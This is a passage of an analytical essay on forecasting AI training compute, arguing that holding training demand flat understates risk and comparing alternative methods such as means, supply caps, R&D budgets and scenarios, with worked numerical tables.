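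A no-change forecast, which repeats the latest value for every future date, is a standard baseline, and more complicated methods sometimes fail to beat it. The economists Richard Meese and Kenneth Rogoff found in 1983 that no-change forecasts predicted exchange rates up to a year ahead as well as the economic models of the time. But exchange rates have no strong trend. For a series that has grown steadily, the matching baseline repeats the latest growth rate instead of the latest level. For compute used in the largest training runs, that rate would be 4x to 5x a year, and a forecaster who holds the level constant would need evidence that this growth will stop.

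Readers can also easily see a constant, question it and replace it, whereas they may miss a weak assumption in a forecast that makes ten about algorithms and investment. But they can just as easily miss the assumptions behind the constant's starting value. *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (Kim, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) adds AI computing to a model of energy and the economy. Its baseline holds electricity use per FLOP constant at twice the 2023 value from earlier research, a doubling made to match observed electricity use. The paper reports this adjustment, but a reader who knew only that efficiency was constant would miss it. The gap can be larger for training. OpenAI's final training runs cost about a tenth of what it spent on R&D compute in 2024, so "today's level" could mean either of two numbers that differ by about a factor of ten.

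Holding training constant also isolates the effect of inference, which is useful in a sensitivity test, where the forecaster changes one assumption at a time. Kim and colleagues varied how strongly demand for AI computing responds to prices and to incomes, and kept the baseline efficiency fixed. The price response changed electricity demand by no more than 5%, while the strongest income response raised it by about 150% by mid-century. But they present these runs as an exploration of possible conditions, not a forecast. A forecaster can't as easily treat training and inference as independent, because a developer with more users has more reason to train its models further and more revenue to pay for it.

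Finally, training may still be too large a share of AI compute in 2030 to ignore. McKinsey's *The future AI workload* forecasts that inference will take more than half of AI compute by then, which could leave training with almost half. Training compute can also grow while its share falls, as in the forecast by Futurum (2026).

Training's share can also grow from a low level. EPRI cites a 2022 paper reporting that Facebook used 70% of its AI power for inference, 20% for training and 10% for experiments. The company, now Meta, may not yet have been training very large language models. It has since set up a frontier laboratory, and the old split is weak evidence of how the laboratory uses its chips.

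### A four-year forecast

Suppose an industry uses 100 units of compute a year, 50 for training and 50 for inference, and inference doubles every year. The last three columns give the total under three assumptions about training.

| Year | Inference | Total if training halves yearly | Total if training is flat | Total if training doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
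| 1 | 100 | 125 | 150 | 200 |
| 2 | 200 | 213 | 250 | 400 |
| 3 | 400 | 406 | 450 | 800 |
| 4 | 800 | 803 | 850 | 1,600 |

If training halves every year, the flat forecast is 47 units too high, an error of 6%. If training doubles every year, the forecast is 750 units too low and misses almost half of the total. The flat forecast can never be more than 50 units too high, because training can't fall below zero, but there is no arithmetic limit on how far it can be too low.

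The errors become lopsided over time. After one year, the flat forecast is 25 units too high or 50 too low, which a company could probably tolerate in an annual budget. The errors would be harder to tolerate when planning a power station that takes five years to plan and build.

In the flat forecast, training's share falls from 50% to 6% by the fourth year. Citing that 6% as a reason not to worry about training would be circular, because it follows from the assumption that training stays flat. If training doubles each year instead, its share stays at 50%.

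Doubling every year is within the range of observed growth. Compute per model grew 1.6x a year for the leading models between 2023 and 2025, and 5x a year for the largest runs. Even at 1.6x a year, training demand would reach 328 units in four years, bringing the total to 1,128 and making the flat forecast 25% too low.

### Median and mean

A forecaster who thinks training compute is equally likely to halve or double might hold it flat as a middle estimate. This gives the median outcome, but the mean is higher because doubling adds more than halving takes away. After one year, 50 units of training would become either 25 or 100, for a mean of 62.5.

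Over several years, the gap depends on whether a rise or fall in one year continues into the next. The example here covers five years and measures training as a multiple of its starting level.

If a single coin toss decides the direction for all five years, training ends at 32 times the start or at 1/32 of it. The mean is

(32 + 1/32) / 2 ≈ 16

If there is a new toss every year, the mean grows by a factor of (2 + 0.5) / 2 = 1.25 each year, which gives

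1.25^5 ≈ 3.05

A flat forecast is a median in both cases, but the mean is 16 times the starting level in one case and about 3 times in the other. (With an even number of equally likely outcomes, any value between the middle two is a median, and the flat forecast is their midpoint in terms of ratios.)

If a new coin toss sets the direction each year, rises and falls partly cancel. Of the 32 possible five-year sequences, 20 end at half or double the starting level, and only one reaches 32 times that level. If a single toss sets the direction for all five years, nothing cancels, and the probability of a 32-fold rise is one half. In an intermediate case, where each year has an 80% chance of repeating the previous year's direction, the mean after five years is about 8 times the starting level.

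In the four-year forecast above, mean training is 402 units if one trend persists and 122 if the years are independent. The mean total is therefore 1,202 or 922, compared with 850 in the flat forecast.

Expecting a flat mean requires a strong view about the direction. If each year's change is independent, halving would have to be twice as likely as doubling. If a single trend persists for five years, halving every year would have to be 32 times as likely as doubling every year. Either view contradicts holding training flat because the direction is unknown.

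The evidence on whether training compute keeps growing at the same rate is mixed but favours long trends. According to EPRI, compute for AI models grew about 1.4x a year before the early 2010s. The largest runs then grew 6.7x a year until 2018, and growth since has been 4.2x a year. The rate has changed only a couple of times and stayed similar for years in between. This is partly because large sites take years to build and developers reserve capacity well in advance, so earlier orders largely determine how much compute a developer has in any year.

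The size of a single developer's final training runs has been less regular. OpenAI's final run shrank from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, then grew again with GPT-6 Astra. Total training demand should be steadier, because a developer can use the chips for experiments when a final run is small.

Kim and colleagues find that how long chips keep improving matters for electricity as well. In their model, demand growth can start to outweigh efficiency gains decades earlier or later, depending on whether chips improve quickly and then plateau or improve more slowly for longer.

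Almost all of the mean of 16 comes from the single outcome in which training grows 32-fold, and a shortage of chips might prevent that outcome. If chip supply limited training to ten times its starting level, the mean would drop from 16 to 5, while the median would stay at 1. A forecaster who uses the mean therefore has to estimate the highest outcomes, which are the hardest to estimate.

### If chip supply fixes the total

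The best defence of holding training demand flat is that chips are scarce. If developers buy every chip that manufacturers can make, production determines the total number sold, and a mistake about training demand only changes how those chips are divided between training and other uses.

Suppose that in the fourth year the industry wants 800 units of compute for training and 800 for inference, but only 1,000 are available. The forecaster who held training flat at 50 units predicted a total of 850, which is 15% too low instead of the 47% it would be if supply met all demand. The predicted split between training and inference would still be badly wrong. Training would get 200 units if developers served their users first and 500 if they split the shortage evenly. The unmet demand for 600 units would lead to higher prices, limits on use and postponed training runs.

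*Tracking Trillions* (Lee and Greenbaum, 2026), a paper from Goldman Sachs's research institute, takes a similar position. Its baseline for investment in AI chips, data centres and power is about $7.6 trillion from 2026 to 2031. Lee and Greenbaum conclude that the mix of training and inference has little effect on this total and mainly changes when the investment brings in revenue. The longer training dominates, the later that revenue comes. They find that the total depends much more on how long chips last and how much data centres cost to build.

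Lee and Greenbaum's method makes this conclusion hard to avoid, because it starts from forecasts of Nvidia's revenue and works out the buildings and power that the chips sold would need. Once chip sales are fixed, the mix of training and other uses can't change the total needed, but the sales forecasts must already assume some amount of training. A long period of heavy training could also reduce investment by postponing revenue. Lee and Greenbaum describe a similar effect from long construction delays, which could make investors doubt that revenue will arrive and lead them to scale back.

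Supply is close to fixed for a year or two, and rising chip rental prices suggest it was tight in 2026. Over four or five years, manufacturers can adjust production to orders. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If total capacity grew at that rate, 100 units of capacity would become about 3,900 in four years, more than twice what the industry would want even if training demand doubled every year.

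The limit looks very different in electrical power. EPRI estimates that AI data centres had about 10 gigawatts of capacity worldwide in 2025, and projects 2030 capacity in several ways:

| Basis of the projection | Growth per year | Worldwide capacity in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip production expands aggressively | 70% | 140 GW |
| Recent trend in installed chips | 64% | 120 GW |
| Large cloud companies' investment keeps growing as in 2025 | 40% (investment) | 100 GW |
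| Investment grows much more slowly | 5% (investment) | 60 GW |

If power grows 64% a year, 100 units become 723 in four years. The flat forecast requires 850, including 800 for inference, so there wouldn't be enough power for inference even if training used none. Whether scarcity justifies holding training flat therefore depends on the forecast's horizon and on whether it is measured in FLOP or gigawatts.

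Forecasts of supply have a decent record so far. Dean expected the world's stock of AI chips to grow 2.25x a year from 10 million H100-equivalents, reaching about 22 million after one year. Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold roughly 20 million by the end of 2025. Dean's forecast of how a leading company would divide its compute did worse over the same period, though one year is a short test.

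### The alternatives on the same numbers

Other methods give quite different answers for the fourth year. Inference is 800 units in every row but the last. The R&D budget rows count all 50 units of training as R&D compute and use the 49% yearly gain in computing per dollar.

| Method | Training in year 4 | Total in year 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant level | 50 | 850 |
| Growth that fades: training doubles at first, then growth slows each year | 183 | 983 |
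| Constant share of one half | 800 | 1,600 |
| Constant R&D budget | 246 | 1,046 |
| R&D budget grows 20% a year | 511 | 1,311 |
| Three scenarios | 3, 50 or 800 | 803, 850 or 1,600 |
| Probability distribution, independent years | mean 122 | mean 922 |
| Probability distribution, one persistent trend | mean 402 | mean 1,202 |
| Supply cap of 1,000 | 200 to 500 | 1,000 |

The fading row shows a damped trend. Training doubles in the first year, and each later year's growth factor is the square root of the previous year's, so training never exceeds four times its starting level. This suits a forecaster who expects growth to slow but doesn't think it has stopped. The speed of the slowdown is a guess, but holding training flat is an extreme version of the same guess, because it assumes growth stops immediately.

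Assuming a constant share lets training grow with the industry, but it also carries any error in the inference forecast over to training. If inference reached only 400 units, the method would cut training to 400 as well. Shares do change, and OpenAI's R&D share fell from about three quarters to about half in one year. But a moderate change in the share causes a smaller error than holding the level of training constant. If training's share fell from 50% to 30%, training would still reach 343 units, nearly seven times the flat figure.

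A forecast based on R&D budgets uses figures that companies plan in advance and sometimes disclose. Holding the budget constant gives the constant-spending case described earlier, in which training compute still grows almost fivefold in four years because computing gets cheaper. This forecast will be somewhat high, since R&D budgets also pay for staff's own use of AI models.

Estimating the size of final training runs from R&D budgets requires another assumption, about the share of R&D compute that goes to final runs. At the shares Epoch AI found for three companies, final runs could have used anywhere from 5 to 11 out of every 50 units of R&D compute. Estimating a developer's total R&D compute from the size of a known run is just as uncertain.

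Scenarios let a forecast cover both growth and decline. They are more useful if each one has a cause that readers can track. For its projections of the number of large models, Epoch AI built a conservative and an aggressive scenario from three inputs: investment in the largest run, the number of models released each year, and how many of them come close to the largest run. Readers can't check a scenario labelled only "training doubles" until the doubling has happened. If the forecaster attaches no probabilities, many readers will treat the middle scenario, in which training stays flat, as the forecast.

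A full probability distribution deals with that problem but can give a false sense of precision. EPRI used one to estimate growth in the power draw of a single frontier run. It repeatedly drew growth rates for training compute, chip efficiency and run length and combined them. Each rate came from a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the rate follows a bell curve. The median result was growth of 2.6x a year, with a 10% chance of less than 2.2x and a 10% chance of more than 2.9x. Over five years, growth of 2.6x a year would multiply power by about 120, compared with about 50 at 2.2x and about 205 at 2.9x.

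With a range this narrow, the mean after five years would be only about 15% above the median. The range is narrow because EPRI estimated the uncertainty about compute growth from past data, and EPRI warns that the future is less certain than those data suggest. The simulation also treats the three growth rates as independent, although more efficient chips might lead developers to train larger models instead of saving power. For this reason EPRI also shows the historical trend in power on its own, as a more cautious forecast. Someone who can't say whether training will rise or fall needs a much wider distribution, and then the choice between median and mean matters a great deal.

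### Which method suits which purpose

Grid planners need to know how many gigawatts will arrive, where and when, so the split between training and inference matters as well as the national total. Training has usually needed large clusters of connected machines, while companies can spread inference over many sites. EPRI cites a report for the US Department of Energy which found that operators could send users' requests to regions with spare power. A planner who held training flat might forecast the national total correctly but fail to anticipate a gigawatt campus.

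The costs of the two errors also differ. Suppose a unit of missing capacity costs four times as much as a unit of unused capacity. Expected cost is then lowest if the planner builds for the 80th percentile, the level that demand has an 80% chance of not exceeding:

4 / (4 + 1) = 80%

In the four-year example, the 80th percentile of the total is 1,000 units if the years are independent and 1,600 if one trend persists. The flat forecast of 850 is too low in both cases. If unused capacity cost more than a shortage, the planner should build for less than the median. EPRI points out that a data centre too large for its training runs can serve users or train smaller models, which makes overbuilding less costly for the owner. But a power line to a campus that nobody builds has fewer other uses.

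Scenarios for individual sites, with a limit from chip supply on the national total, therefore suit grid planning best.

Production is the best guide to chip demand over the next year or two, as long as buyers take every chip available. Further ahead, R&D budgets are a better starting point for forecasting training demand, to which a separate forecast of inference should be added. A chipmaker estimating its expected revenue needs the mean of the demand forecast rather than the median.

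Changes in training compute affect chip sales more than they affect total compute, because most sales add to the stock of chips. If chips last five years and their performance doesn't improve, keeping 50 units of training compute running takes 10 units of new chips a year. Doubling it to 100 in one year takes 60, six times as much. Lee and Greenbaum consider chip lives from three to seven years. At three years, a constant level needs about 17 units of new chips a year, and at seven years only 7, so assuming flat training demand doesn't determine even how many chips are sold for training.

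Lee and Greenbaum also distinguish two ways buyers can respond to cheaper computing. Buyers may need a fixed amount and spend less, or they may use more and spend about as much as before. Holding training FLOP constant assumes the first response. Lee and Greenbaum think the second is closer to present conditions, partly because cheaper compute allows larger models and longer training runs.

Capability forecasts are where a flat assumption does most harm, since inference can't hide a mistake about training. What matters is effective compute, E = A × C. If algorithmic efficiency, A, grows 3x a year for four years, E grows as follows:

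| Compute per model | Growth of E per year | Growth of E in four years |
|---|---|---|
| Halves yearly | 1.5x | 5x |
| Constant | 3x | 81x |
| Doubles yearly | 6x | 1,296x |

The constant case is off by a factor of 16 in either direction. Constant total training demand also doesn't imply a constant C. Forecasts should use a joint distribution over C and A, with the size of available clusters as an upper limit. They shouldn't treat C and A as independent, since some algorithmic gains seem to appear only in larger runs.

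### When to drop the assumption

R&D spending is probably the most useful signal of whether training compute is flat, because companies report it and it covers experiments as well as final runs. If a dollar buys 49% more computing each year, R&D compute spending has to fall by about a third a year for the number of FLOP to stay constant. A forecaster should therefore drop the assumption for any developer whose spending is level or rising.

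The assumption has already failed that test at Anthropic. Tom's Hardware estimates that the company's spending on compute for training, research and internal use rose about fivefold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Even if staff's own use of Claude made up half of the later spending and none of the earlier spending, the rest would still have risen about 2.5-fold.

The size of final runs is a weaker signal because outside estimates can be wrong by a factor of two or three. An estimated 50% increase in compute from one model to the next is therefore little evidence of growth, but an increase of five times or more at several developers within a year would be hard to explain by errors alone. The number of large models is another check. In 2025, Epoch AI extrapolated past trends to about 30 models above 1e26 FLOP by the start of 2027. A much lower count would suggest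 that training is growing more slowly, although the count would also be lower if developers kept their figures secret.

Once the frontier developers' share of the world's AI compute stops rising, a supply cap would be a better guide than any trend in developers' budgets. Epoch AI calculates that continued growth of 4x a year would then require total investment in AI chips and data centres to more than double annually, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Assuming a constant level of FLOP still wouldn't be justified, because even constant investment would continue to add newer and better chips for years.

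Evidence that training compute is flat or falling would have to come from total R&D compute. A smaller flagship model isn't enough, as GPT-5 showed. Stronger evidence would be several leading developers cutting their R&D compute for a year or longer while their models kept improving at the usual pace.

Delays for safety reasons could also lower training demand, but only if they last. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's prospectus mentions a delay in training a powerful new model because of security concerns, and OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August 2026. Two weeks is 4% of a year, and a developer can usually run other experiments on the chips during a pause. A pause of several months that also stopped experiments would be a reason to lower that year's forecast. The forecast for later years would depend on whether the developer cancelled its orders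 for new chips or only postponed the runs.
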